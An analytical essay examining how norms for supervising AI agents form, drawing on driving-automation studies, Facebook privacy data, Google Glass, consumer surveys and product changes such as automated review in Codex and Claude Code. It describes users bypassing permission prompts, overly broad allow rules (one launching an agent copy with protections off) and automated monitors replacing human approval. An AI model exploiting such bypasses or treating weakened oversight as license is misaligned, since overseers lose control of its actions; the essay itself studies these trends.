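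Rules of this kind may also spread between teams with little discussion. Developers often give agents "skills", reusable packages of instructions for a type of task. Salerno and colleagues cite research by Gao and colleagues, who found that developers commonly copy one another's skills, adapting the working instructions but leaving the constraints on the agent's behaviour largely unchanged. A restriction that one programmer wrote after a bad experience, or a permission that one granted carelessly, could therefore govern agents in hundreds of projects. The people who copy a skill may never have read that part, in which case a widespread rule reflects one author's judgement and is weak evidence of what the others consider acceptable.

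Disapproval is clearest for work that people pass on to others. A study by Baltes and colleagues, cited by Salerno and colleagues, examined how developers discuss "AI slop", or low-quality material made with AI. The complaints were about the burden on reviewers, the quality of the code and the wider harm from such contributions. A developer who reads them can learn that at least some of her peers think she should check an agent's output before sending it to anyone else. Normative expectations form from this kind of information.

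Those complaints fit Bicchieri's view that norms develop where what is convenient for one person burdens another. A developer who submits code she hasn't read saves time at her reviewer's expense. But people who post about slop are probably more annoyed by it than those who don't. They also object to the result, regardless of the agent's permission settings. They would have no complaint about a programmer who let her agent run all night without permission prompts and then went through every line in the morning.

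## Did earlier technologies change what people accept?

AI agents are too new to show how norms about them develop over many years, but partly self-driving cars, social networks and wearable cameras have longer histories. In each case, a company offered people a convenience that exposed them, or those around them, to a new risk.

### Accepting a risk and finding it acceptable

The engineer Chauncey Starr thought that behaviour alone could reveal how much risk people accept. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), he assumed that society had found a reasonable balance between the dangers and benefits of familiar activities by trial and error. He then compared deaths per hour of exposure with a rough dollar value of the benefit for activities such as driving, flying and hunting. He concluded that, for the same benefit, people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from activities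 they choose as from those that others impose on them. He also estimated that accepted risk rises with the cube of the benefit:

accepted risk ∝ benefit³

By this rule, if an activity becomes twice as useful, people will accept eight times the risk. The effect is smaller in the earlier model of permission prompts, where doubling the time saved by skipping a prompt only doubles the error rate at which skipping is worthwhile. Either way, a user may take on more risk because her agent has become more useful, even though her attitude to risk hasn't changed.

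Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues challenged Starr's assumption in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978). They asked 76 people from the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, and how much risk would be acceptable for each. The participants generally considered the current risks too high, and the risks they perceived were only weakly related to the benefits. But they were willing to accept more risk from things they considered more beneficial. People may therefore want the trade-off between risk and benefit that Starr described, without believing that current risks reflect it.

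People may live with a risk they would find unacceptable because they don't know about it or have no safer alternative. A programmer whose deadline leaves no time for permission prompts has accepted the risk of auto-approval in Starr's sense, but she may still think it's too high. Questionnaires can understate what people accept, because respondents can demand more safety without giving anything up. To tell whether a technology changed what people accept, we need to know both what they did and what they thought of the risk.

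### Drivers who paid less attention

Partial driving automation keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the car in front, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. This is similar to the role of a user who has turned off an AI agent's permission prompts and is supposed to watch the agent instead.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, and MIT lent Volvo S90s to volunteers around Boston for four weeks and filmed them driving. *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) reports on the first ten drivers. The longer they used Pilot Assist, Volvo's partial automation, the more likely they were to handle a phone or take both hands off the wheel.

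*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) extended the analysis to 29 drivers, split into three groups because dealers had updated the cars' software twice during the study. The table shows the share of highway driving time they spent on distracting activities that needed their eyes and hands, such as eating, grooming, or using a phone or the car's controls.

| | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Manual driving, weeks 1–2 | Manual driving, weeks 3–4 |
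|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 5.7% of 1.6 hours | 18.8% of 1.0 hours | 12.1% | 16.8% |
| Group B | 7.4% of 2.4 hours | 24.7% of 0.6 hours | 12.8% | 9.6% |
| Group C | 31.8% of 18.0 hours | 33.7% of 7.9 hours | 15.2% | 18.7% |

In groups A and B, the share of Pilot Assist time that drivers spent distracted more than tripled, although the increase in group A was not statistically significant. Drivers in group C were distracted about a third of the time from the start. They drove more on highways than the others, their training had emphasised the system's benefits, and their cars had the latest software, so it's impossible to say which of these differences mattered.

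The hours in the table are group totals, and some are very small. Group B's ten drivers used Pilot Assist for a combined 36 minutes or so in the second half of the trial and were distracted for about nine of them. In the first half they were distracted for almost eleven minutes, but they used the system much more, so distraction took up a smaller share of the time. If the more careful drivers were the ones who stopped using it, the share could have risen without any individual becoming less attentive. Reagan and colleagues acknowledge that this probably exaggerated the change in the original trial. Drivers in groups A and C also became more distracted when they drove manually, perhaps because they got used to a borrowed car full of cameras.

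One widely reported figure from the trial is probably too high. IIHS stated in a correction to its *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) that the first ten drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month with Pilot Assist as at the beginning. The later analysis of the same group gives a ratio of about 17 only for Pilot Assist compared with manual driving in the last two weeks. With Pilot Assist, the odds of having both hands off the wheel were about 9.6 times as high in the last two weeks as in the first two (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 33). Even in the last two weeks, the drivers had both hands off the wheel for only 6.2% of their time with Pilot Assist, which was less than four minutes for all ten combined.

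Drivers can be more distracted without tolerating more risk, because a glance at a phone may be less dangerous when the car steers itself. If the system halved the danger of each glance and drivers glanced twice as often, crashes would be as common as before and drivers would be accepting the same risk. IIHS (2024) found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. This fits that explanation, but also the simpler one that the systems never made driving safer.

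Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, studied what drivers learn from a system that monitors them. Fourteen volunteers who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. When the car's Autopilot system detected no force on the steering wheel for a while, it showed a reminder. If the driver didn't respond, it sounded alerts, and eventually slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

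Over four weeks, first reminders rose by 26%, from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while escalated alerts fell by 64%, from 4.2 to 1.5. The drivers had learned to respond before the alerts escalated, but they weren't paying more attention. In the seconds around a first reminder, the share of time with no hands on the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in the fourth week than in the first. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that drivers also looked away from the road more during these periods.

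A company that measured supervision by how well drivers responded to its alerts would have concluded that supervision was improving. A company could make the same mistake with permission prompts, because a user who approves each one within a second never holds up the agent and is recorded as reviewing every action.

About half of the reminders came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it enough for the sensor to detect. A driver who gets a reminder while already doing what the manual requires has reason to treat it as a nuisance.

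A system's design may also affect what people think they can safely do with it. *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2023) found that 53% of regular users of Cadillac's Super Cruise were comfortable treating it as self-driving, compared with 42% for Tesla's Autopilot and 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. People chose their own cars, so differences between each brand's buyers may explain some of the gap.

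Drivers get much better feedback than users of agents. A driver can see her car drift out of its lane, and she may be hurt if it does. An agent can delete the wrong folder without anyone noticing for weeks. If people pay less attention even when their own lives are at stake, users of agents are unlikely to stay vigilant. But a programmer can often review an agent's work afterwards and undo the dangerous parts, which a driver can't do with a journey. The driving studies are therefore a good guide to how people watch a system continuously, but a poor guide to how carefully they review finished work.

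### Riders trust robotaxis, but most people don't

Robotaxis go further than partial automation because they have no driver and the passenger has nothing to supervise. People who have ridden in one trust them far more than people who haven't. InTransition's *Safety Ranks #1 for Consumers of Robotaxis* reports that the market research company J.D. Power found in 2024 that 76% of riders had confidence in fully automated vehicles, compared with 34% of non-riders in cities with robotaxis and 20% of the general population.

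Some of that gap existed before anyone got into a car. J.D. Power's *New JD Power Study Evaluates Consumer Views on Robotaxis* (2023) describes the riders as early adopters of new technology. In that study, 47% of riders said they gained trust during a ride, so riding does seem to reassure people. But ITS Digest reports that another 51% kept the high level of trust they already had, and 2% lost trust. A few safe rides are also weak evidence about rare failures.

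The general public has not become noticeably more comfortable with driverless cars. In February 2026, Pew Research Center found that 7% of American adults would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one and 16% somewhat comfortable, while 71% would be uncomfortable. In May, 61% told YouGov they weren't enthusiastic about the development of driverless cars.

Surveys over several years don't show a steady rise in acceptance. The share of drivers who told the American Automobile Association (AAA) that they were afraid of self-driving vehicles jumped from 55% in 2022 to 68% in 2023 (Automotive Fleet, 2023), then fell to about 60% by 2025 (Puma, *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*). The share who would trust one to carry them rose from 9% in 2024 to 13% in 2025, but it had been 15% in 2022 (Kelley Blue Book). Four points is about the smallest change that a survey of 888 people can detect.

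These national figures are a poor measure of how riding in a driverless car affects attitudes, because so few people have done it. Only 5% of American adults had ridden in one, according to Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026). Even if riding caused the whole gap in confidence between 20% and 76%, it would raise the national average by only about three percentage points. A product can therefore change its users' attitudes considerably with little effect on public opinion.

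Drivers may even be coming to prefer systems they have to supervise. Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues (2026), in *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025*, found that comfort with robotaxis and privately owned automated cars declined over those years, while preferences shifted towards partial automation. People may like partial automation because it leaves them in charge, yet the drivers in the Volvo and Tesla studies supervised their cars less and less over time.

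### Facebook and the return of public sharing

In January 2010, Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, told an interviewer that people had become comfortable sharing more information "more openly and with more people". He called this a social norm that had evolved, and said Facebook's role was to keep its system up to date with such norms. A month earlier, Facebook had changed its privacy settings to make more information public.

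*Silent Listeners* (Stutzman, Gross and Acquisti, 2012) provides an unusually good test of his claim because it followed the same 5,076 users from 2005 to 2011. All had joined Carnegie Mellon University's Facebook network by 2005, and most were undergraduates at the time. Each year, the researchers viewed their profiles from an account that belonged to the network but had no friends, and recorded what a stranger at the university could see. The table shows the share of these users who made each item visible.

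| | 2005 | 2007 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hometown | 78.5% | 61.1% | 13.6% | 33.3% | 40.8% |
| High school | 86.0% | 60.6% | 21.9% | 39.2% | 41.3% |
| Favourite music | 66.9% | 44.5% | 13.5% | 36.8% | 36.2% |
| Date of birth | 86.2% | 64.5% | 22.4% | 14.6% | 13.2% |
| Political affiliation | 60.4% | 42.3% | 13.6% | 8.2% | 5.8% |

In October 2009, three months before Zuckerberg's interview, each of the twelve items in the study was shared by fewer of these users than in any earlier year. Sharing of some items then rebounded. Someone who saw only the hometown figures for 2009 to 2011 might well agree with Zuckerberg that people had become more open.

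Stutzman and colleagues conclude that changes to Facebook probably caused the rebound in public sharing, and that users had not developed a wish to share more publicly. In April 2010, Facebook began to turn hometowns, schools and interests into links to public pages. It asked users to link everything, choose pages individually (in smaller print) or decide later, and gave them no button to refuse. The change didn't cover dates of birth and political affiliations, and users went on hiding those. If they had come to care less about privacy, they would presumably have shared these details more freely too.

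The long decline before 2009 isn't clear evidence of a changing norm either. Facebook introduced more detailed privacy settings during those years, and users got better at using them. Their audience also grew. The researchers found 6,380 possible profiles in the university's network in 2005 and more than 15,000 in 2009, so a student who was happy to share her birthday with the smaller group might have hidden it from the larger one without changing her mind about privacy. These students also weren't typical of Facebook's later users, many of whom joined under quite different settings.

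Zuckerberg was probably right that people were sharing more in total. Stutzman and colleagues estimate that users disclosed more to their friends over time, partly because Facebook kept adding things to share, such as status updates and tagged photos. But these disclosures also reached Facebook, outside apps and, indirectly, advertisers, all of which the researchers call "silent listeners". They suggest that detailed controls over what friends could see may have made users feel in control and drawn their attention away from these other recipients. An agent's settings could have a similar effect. A programmer who has carefully chosen which commands need her approval may give little thought to what the agent sends to the company that runs it.

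The closest parallel with agents is the effect of a new default. Because Anthropic made automated review the starting mode in Claude Code, a rise in the use of that mode is weak evidence of what users consider proper supervision. By May 2011, most of the items that had become public on Facebook had not returned to their earlier levels, but that doesn't prove users were happy with the change, since many may never have noticed it. Users of agents are more likely to notice when permission prompts disappear, so those who keep the new default have at least had a chance to object.

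Facebook users can see each other's choices more easily than users of agents can. A student who saw her classmates' hometowns and music on their profiles could easily conclude that sharing them was normal. Agents' permission settings are mostly private, so a change in default may spread a practice without anyone seeing how common it is. In both cases people get little feedback about harm. For example, someone who loses a job because of her public profile may never find out why.

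### Google Glass and the people in front of the camera

Google Glass was a pair of glasses with a small screen and a camera. From 2013, Google sold an early version for $1,500 to people it called Explorers. Some bars and cafés banned it, and in 2014 Google advised Explorers not to be "creepy or rude". Google stopped selling this version in January 2015 but kept making Glass for workplaces until 2023.

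In *Ethics from Within* (2019), the philosophers Olya Kudina and Peter-Paul Verbeek analysed YouTube comments about Google Glass. They argued that the commenters were both judging the device against a fixed idea of privacy and working out what privacy could mean when anyone wearing glasses might be recording. The comments show which objections people raised but not how many people shared them, and many of the commenters had probably never met anyone wearing the device.

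Starr's distinction between chosen and imposed risks may help explain the hostility to Glass. Wearers chose the device and benefited from it, while the people in front of the camera risked being recorded and got nothing in return. They could also see the device, so they knew whom to blame. Bicchieri would expect a norm to develop in this kind of conflict. But Glass was also expensive, with a short battery life and few obvious uses, so it might have failed even if nobody had minded the camera.

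Its failure didn't stop people from buying later camera glasses. EssilorLuxottica, which makes camera glasses with Meta, reported in February 2025 that it had sold two million pairs since late 2023. People may have become more tolerant of wearable cameras, or they may just notice them less because the newer glasses look much like ordinary sunglasses.

Agents can also impose risks on other people, who usually have even less chance to notice. When someone lets an agent manage her inbox, it can read messages her friends wrote in confidence and might forward them to the wrong person. Her friends never agreed to this, and they would see only an ordinary email address. If they knew, some might object as strongly as the customers of those cafés did.

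## Does the wider public accept what heavy users accept?

Most people have never had to decide how closely to supervise an agent. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026, and fewer than one in 200 named agents as the kind of AI that first came to mind. Most respondents to surveys about agents therefore have to imagine a product they haven't used, and their answers depend heavily on what the question leads them to imagine.

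Many of the sponsors also have a commercial interest in the answer. Ping Identity and Okta sell software that controls who can log in to an account and what they can do there, so both companies benefit if people worry about agents. Croud, an advertising agency, benefits if people are eager to shop with agents.

### From 3% to 69%

Four surveys asked, in different ways, whether people would let an AI buy things without approving each purchase themselves. YouGov published its own results. Biometric Update's *Consumer trust in autonomous agents sinks following security incidents* reported Ping's, TechRadar's *Are we finally starting to trust agents?* reported Accenture's, and ConsumerAffairs reported Croud's.

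| Sponsor | Who answered | What they agreed to | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ping Identity | Consumers in several countries, 2026 | Routine transactions without final approval | 3% |
| Accenture | Over 25,000 consumers in 16 countries | An agent that shops and pays without their approval | 9% |
| YouGov | 1,000 Americans, 7 April 2026 | Some spending without final approval | At most 20% |
| Croud | Over 2,000 Americans, dates undisclosed | An AI buying something without approval of that transaction | 69% |

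Ping's 3% probably far understates how many people would accept such purchases. Another 5% were comfortable with AI acting with their approval, 29% with recommendations and 56% with low-stakes support. The four figures total 93%, which suggests that each person could pick only one answer. If so, someone happy to let an AI both recommend shoes and reorder printer paper had to choose one. In the same survey, only 22% said they would allow no financial transactions.

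Croud's 69% has the opposite problem, because it includes anyone who would let an AI buy at least one kind of product. Someone who would trust it only to buy kitchen roll counts as much as someone who would let it do all their shopping. Half of Croud's respondents were comfortable with AI buying products in at least three categories. For example, if the survey offered ten categories, and half of the respondents accepted exactly three while another 19% accepted one, average support per category would be only 17%.

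YouGov asked people to imagine an agent shopping for them, then asked, "how much would you be comfortable with it spending without your final approval?" This wording drew attention to both the money and the missing check. Of those asked, 56% wouldn't let an AI shop for them at all, 24% would insist on approving every transaction, and 10% would allow more than $25 without approval. At most another 10% would allow a smaller sum.

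Similar survey questions can produce different answers. Chain Store Age reports that 60% of respondents to a Visa survey would not let an AI spend any amount without approval. Up to 40% would therefore allow some spending, twice YouGov's figure. Differences in who was surveyed could explain such a gap. For example, Search Engine Land's *77% use AI to shop* describes a survey of 1,009 American consumers in which nearly a third would not let AI spend their money. But more than three quarters of the respondents had recently used AI to help them shop, so they may have been unusually open to it.

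Survey results that seem to conflict can also be compatible. Riskified, a fraud-prevention company, found that 55% of its respondents were uncomfortable with agents making purchases for them, according to Chain Store Age. If that figure and Croud's 69% both held for the same population, at least 24% of people would be uncomfortable with such purchases in general but would still allow some kind of purchase.

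### The same people, asked three ways

Accenture's survey is more useful for studying the effect of wording, because the same people answered several questions. In it, 74% were willing to let agents do specific tasks such as negotiating a deal, handling a complaint, reordering a product or managing subscription renewals. 32% would let an agent make the final choice of what to buy, within limits such as price and brand, though according to Chain Store Age the customer would still make the payment. Only 9% would let the agent shop and pay by itself.

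Suppose a household runs out of coffee. A respondent in the 74% may picture an agent that prepares the usual order and waits for her to confirm it, since the named tasks don't specify who approves what. In the second case, the agent picks a coffee under $15 and she presses the button to pay. In the third, the agent orders and pays for the coffee without her approval. Depending on which case it described, an accurate headline could report that three quarters of consumers accept agents or that fewer than a tenth do.

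We can't use the fall from 32% to 9% to measure how much the payment step matters, because the 9% question also dropped the limits on price and preference. Some people might let an agent pay for coffee under $15 but not for whatever it chose. In line with this, Forrester's *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* reports that the few people who accept autonomous payments mostly accept them for routine or cheap items, or under strict preset rules. To separate the effects, a survey would have to describe the same purchase to everyone and vary the price cap and the payment step at random.

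People are also more willing to let AI act for them if they can undo its actions. In Okta's 2026 survey, 37% of North American consumers were ready to let AI make final decisions and act for them, or handle routine tasks and less important decisions. Help Net Security's *Most consumers aren't ready to let AI agents shop unsupervised* reports that willingness rose above 50% for most uses when people could approve or undo the action. That result combines two different forms of oversight. An agent that needs approval does nothing until the user says yes, but if she can only undo its actions, the agent acts first and she has to notice the mistake.

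People who want an undo button may have the same risk tolerance as people who will delegate without one. In the earlier model, the option to return the coffee reduces the loss L, so a person with the same tolerance should accept more autonomy. Expecting someone else to pay for mistakes has a similar effect. SEON, which sells fraud prevention, surveyed 2,026 American adults in October 2026. The Paypers reports that 42% said the ability to reverse mistakes would increase their trust in agents. Of the 885 who had an opinion on who should be responsible for a fraudulent transaction, 65% named the company behind the agent and 14% named themselves.

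Claude also judged most of the actions that programmers leave to their agents to be reversible, in the tool calls that Anthropic studied. A programmer who auto-approves edits to a backed-up project may therefore tolerate no more risk than a shopper who lets an agent order anything she can return. The public's reluctance to let agents spend money doesn't show that people would refuse the risks that programmers accept.

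### Do people ask for approval when nobody mentions it?

Academic researchers have asked about a wider range of tasks. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. Each participant considered nine tasks from different areas of life, such as booking travel, adjusting the heating or getting support when distressed. The researchers asked them to suppose that an AI could do the whole task, and then asked, "how much of the task would you want it to do?"

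Respondents wanted AI to do "the entire amount" of a task in 15% of cases and "none" in 16%. They wanted to hand over the entire task most often for communication (25%) and travel (21%), and least often for mental health and emotional support (10%). They were more enthusiastic about AI than most Americans, with 62% viewing it positively and more than half using language models at least daily. Even people who use AI a lot seem to want it to do only part of most everyday tasks.

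Wheeler and colleagues also asked anyone who wanted at least some automation to describe in their own words how the AI should do the task. One person wanted it to coordinate appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". The researchers conclude that people often prefer an AI that does much of the work but leaves them some involvement or the final say. But only 8.8% of the codable descriptions explicitly mentioned keeping review, approval or control.

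The other 91% may have taken approval for granted or not thought about it. Still, few people mentioned approval unprompted, whereas many demand it when a survey offers it as an option. Polls may therefore exaggerate how much people think about oversight when they use a product that doesn't mention it.

Some people who say they would let an agent buy things for them still expect to approve the purchases. EMARKETER's *AI agents gain traction in ecommerce, driven by Gen Zers and millennials* describes a YouGov survey in which nearly half of the two youngest adult generations said they were at least somewhat likely to let agents buy things for them. Among respondents of all ages who were likely to do so, 28% would still want to approve every purchase, whatever the amount.

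### Users are more willing, but which came first?

Frequent AI users are much more willing than non-users to delegate to it. In late June 2026, YouGov asked 1,126 adult US citizens what they would let AI do without human oversight. Overall, 28% said they would definitely or probably let it negotiate the price of a major purchase. That share was 52% among people who used AI tools at least daily and 8% among those who never used them.

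NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, found in November 2025 that 80% of daily users had at least some trust in information from AI, compared with 20% of people who never used it. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) says that familiarity "appears to build confidence", but the gap could also exist because people who already trusted AI were more likely to use it.

That alone could produce YouGov's figures. Suppose 280 of 1,000 people would let AI negotiate for them, the other 720 would not, and nobody ever changes their mind. If 130 of the willing and 120 of the unwilling become daily users, 52% of daily users are willing. If 20 of the willing and 230 of the unwilling never use AI, 8% of non-users are willing. The remaining 500 people use it occasionally. All the percentages match YouGov's, even though using AI changed nobody's opinion.

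Education, or the kind of job that comes with it, could also account for part of the link between use and trust by increasing both. In NORC's data, 78% of people with a degree used AI in their personal lives and 61% trusted its information, compared with 50% and 41% of those who hadn't gone beyond high school.

After adjusting for education, income and several other differences, Wheeler and colleagues found that people who had already used AI for a task wanted slightly more of it automated, by 0.16 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Each extra point of trust in the agent, on a five-point scale, was associated with wanting 0.47 points more automation. But if using AI for a task builds trust, adjusting for trust removes part of the effect of use, so 0.16 could be too low. It could also be too high, since people probably tried AI first on the tasks they most wanted to avoid.

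Age predicts acceptance less reliably than experience does. SEON found that 65% of Baby Boomers were uncomfortable with an agent using their card details, compared with 34% of Millennials. But Gen Z, the youngest adults, were more uncomfortable than Millennials, at 47%. CBS News' *poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do*, based on a March 2026 survey of 2,500 American adults, found only slight differences by age.

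Young people's willingness to trust AI also depends on the task. In a December 2025 YouGov survey, 20% of Gen Z trusted AI to place an order for them, compared with 12% of Boomers, but Boomers were more willing to trust it to compare prices (66% versus 51%). Young people have also become more negative about AI in general. Gallup reports that 47% of adults under 30 think it does more harm than good, up from 36% in 2025. They may find an agent convenient and still think AI is bad for society.

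### Is the public becoming more willing?

None of the long-running surveys seems to repeat a question about letting an agent act without approval, so there is no good evidence of a trend. Sponsors' surveys from different years can't show a trend either, because their questions differ and we can't separate a change in opinion from the effect of the wording.

Repeated surveys about AI in general show rising use without rising enthusiasm. The share of Americans who told Pew Research Center that they interact with AI at least several times a day rose from 28% in December 2022 to 36% in February 2026. The share who are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life also rose, from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026, according to Pew survey results that SSRS published.

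Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a survey in which the share of American adults who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% to 72% between late 2024 and summer 2026, while overall confidence in AI to act in the public interest barely changed, at 46%. If trying AI had made each new user 20 percentage points more likely to be confident in it, overall confidence should have risen by about 4 points.

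Other influences may have cancelled out such an effect. Confidence fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans, which looks more like a response to national politics than to personal experience with a chatbot. The survey also found that fewer than one in ten Americans would let AI make final decisions without human supervision on matters such as hiring, loans or parole. Institutions make those decisions about people, so someone could oppose AI making any of them and still let an agent manage her email.

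Britain has no better series of surveys on this question. The latest wave of the government's attitude tracker, DSIT's *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024), came out in December 2024, before most people could have used an agent. A newer government survey ran from November 2025 to March 2026, but DSIT notes that this was its first year, so there are no earlier results to compare. Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025) describes the largest international study, which surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. More than half were unwilling to trust AI, but this study too asked about AI in general rather than agents.

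The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has the most suitable design. It surveyed 1,330 American adults in early 2026 and 93% of them again in the summer. A survey like this could show whether people who started using an agent between the two rounds were already comfortable with it or became so afterwards, but this one didn't ask about agents. The share who used AI almost every day also fell from 22% to 16% between the rounds, so even growth in use isn't certain.

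### What people say and what they do

The accountancy and consulting firm EY claims that people's behaviour contradicts their stated worries. Its *Autonomous AI is no longer theoretical* (2026) reports that 16% of people in 23 markets had used AI that acts for them in the previous six months, and that 10% reported using agents to buy products.

These figures on attitudes and behavior are compatible. EY's *UK embraces AI at scale* (2026) found that 14% of 1,000 British consumers were comfortable with fully autonomous AI, so if the rest of the world is similar, the people who delegate could be the ones who are comfortable with it. The share who let agents buy things (10%) is also close to the share in Accenture's survey who were willing to (9%). To find a gap between what people say and what they do, researchers would have to ask the same people about the same action.

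People's reports of using agents are also doubtful when they don't know what counts as one. In SEON's survey, 68% said they use an agent at least weekly for a personal task. But Rutgers found that only 72% of Americans had ever used a major AI tool, so many of SEON's respondents probably counted ordinary chatbots.

Others may delegate without noticing. Amazon's shopping assistant can buy an item when its price falls to a level the customer has set. The customer then has 24 hours to cancel. ConsumerAffairs reports that more than 250 million customers used the assistant during 2026, but not how many used this feature. Someone who told YouGov that she would never let an AI shop for her might still use the feature because she sees it as a price alert or feels that setting the price was approval enough.

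In a Morning Consult poll of 1,501 American adults in May 2026, more than a quarter said that in the past week they had acted on an AI answer without checking it (Washington AI Network, *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide*, 2026). That isn't necessarily careless, since the answer might have concerned something low-stakes, such as a recipe. The poll also doesn't show whether the same people had said that AI answers need checking.

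Yan's experiment on permission rules comes closer to measuring the gap, because participants later approved many of the actions their own rules had prohibited. Answering a survey is much like writing those rules, since the respondent has no task to finish and gains nothing by saying yes. Surveys may therefore understate how much people will let an agent do when it asks them in the middle of a task.

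## Do products drive the change or follow it?

Whether a person lets an agent act in the middle of a task depends partly on whether the product asks her first, and the company that makes the product decides that. But companies also watch what their users do and change their products accordingly. The argument that products both reflect and drive a change in oversight norms joins these two influences into a loop:

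1. Permission prompts get in users' way, and many users work around them.
2. Companies respond by building modes that ask less.
3. They make such a mode the default.
4. New users take the default for the normal and proper way to run an agent.
5. People who think this want still more autonomy, so they start to work around whatever checks remain.

If every step holds, supervision standards could keep loosening without anyone deciding they should. There is good evidence that users work around prompts and that companies respond, but much less on how the new defaults affect people's beliefs.

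### From workaround to default

By default, OpenAI's Codex can read files, edit files in a chosen folder and run commands there. It needs approval for anything beyond these limits, including many harmless network requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026), a post on OpenAI's research blog, describes three ways users react. Some switch to Full Access, which removes the limits. Others write rules that allow far too much. For example, a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI let through any command that begins with "python", and one settings file always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with its protections off. Still others approve commands they don't fully understand, because they are tired or lack the expertise.

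Anthropic's figures on broad allow rules in Claude Code support the same conclusion. Anthropic also reports that Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted automated review because "permission fatigue" was leading its engineers to bypass the checks altogether.

Fatigue may not be the main reason, though. Trębacz and colleagues also complain that prompts often make long background sessions impossible. In the earlier example, a prompt took 5 seconds of the programmer's time and saved her 7.2 on average. But if she goes to lunch for an hour and the agent reaches a prompt after five minutes, it sits idle for the other 55. Even if she minds a second of idle time only a hundredth as much as losing a second of her own, the wait is equivalent to losing 33 seconds, far more than the prompt saves. She has good reason to turn it off even if she isn't tired.

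OpenAI responded in April 2026 by releasing Auto-review, an alternative to the default mode and Full Access. In this mode, a separate agent decides whether Codex may take an action outside its limits. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 720 fell outside the limits and would have prompted the user in manual mode. Auto-review approved 713 of them and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. At those rates, a user would see a prompt about every 3,333 actions instead of about every 14.

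According to Trębacz and colleagues, Auto-review already accounted for most of the text that Codex's desktop version processed inside OpenAI. That share may overstate how many staff preferred it, because sessions that don't stop for approval can run for longer. If Auto-review sessions each processed three times as much text as other sessions, they would account for 56% of the text while making up only 30% of sessions.

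Anthropic went further on 7 August 2026, when it announced that automated review would become the default in Claude Code a week later. Users who had pinned another default kept it, and others who had chosen a different mode might see one prompt inviting them to switch. Enterprise customers and those using Claude through its API or a cloud provider still had to turn automated review on, but Anthropic planned to make it their default within about a month. On 22 October, it said that most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans would get the same default in the next week.

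The October change probably reaches many people who aren't programmers and have never answered a permission prompt. These are the new users the argument is about. But the safety data in Anthropic's announcement come only from Claude Code, so the default now extends to uses that the published evidence doesn't cover.

Even so, the new default doesn't loosen supervision for everyone. In June, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions were starting with the checks bypassed. Automated review was the company's response to that workaround, and users who switch to it from bypass mode get more checks than before.

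User demand wasn't the only reason for the change. Anthropic says that automated review makes it more practical to leave models built for long tasks, such as Claude Opus 5, running for hours, and that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted it complete about 25% more pull requests. These customers chose the mode, so they may have been more productive anyway. But a company that sells agents benefits when they get more done, so it would have reason to reduce prompts even if no user had complained.

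### Demand without a large company behind it

OpenClaw is the best evidence that some people wanted more autonomous agents before large companies made them the default. It is a free, open-source agent that people control by text message. According to O'Reilly, it can manage a calendar, sort email, run scripts and browse the web. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger published it in November 2025 as a weekend project. *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the first version took him an hour.

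It took off in late January 2026 after a post on the technology forum Hacker News. *Agents Unleashed* reports that it drew more Google searches than Claude Code. On GitHub, where developers share software and bookmark projects with stars, it gained 25,000 stars in one day. Within two months it had more stars than React, a popular tool for building websites, had collected in over a decade.

Willison found OpenClaw's adoption incredible "especially given the friction involved in setting it up". That friction makes OpenClaw useful evidence. People tend to stay with a default partly because it takes no effort, but OpenClaw's users had to make an effort to give an agent access to their messages and files. They did so months before Anthropic changed the default in Claude Code.

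Companies then followed OpenClaw's users. Steinberger joined OpenAI in mid-February. Kris Marszalek, who had paid $70 million for the domain name ai.com, advertised a version of OpenClaw for people with no technical skills. Willison (2026) thought it looked like vapourware because visitors could only reserve a username. Microsoft's chief executive compared OpenClaw to a virus in February, but by May the company was testing a product based on it.

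The case is limited evidence of demand for autonomy. Giving a project a star takes one click, and many people who did so may never have installed it. Those who did may have wanted an assistant in their messaging app and accepted its broad access because the assistant couldn't do much otherwise. People willing to struggle through the installation are also unlikely to be typical of the public.

OpenClaw also wasn't independent of the large companies. It runs on models such as Claude and GPT, and some of its users had presumably learned to trust agents by using those companies' products. Users who keep OpenClaw's default settings also accept a risk that its developers chose, since even version 2.0, released in August, doesn't automatically run untrusted code in an isolated environment.

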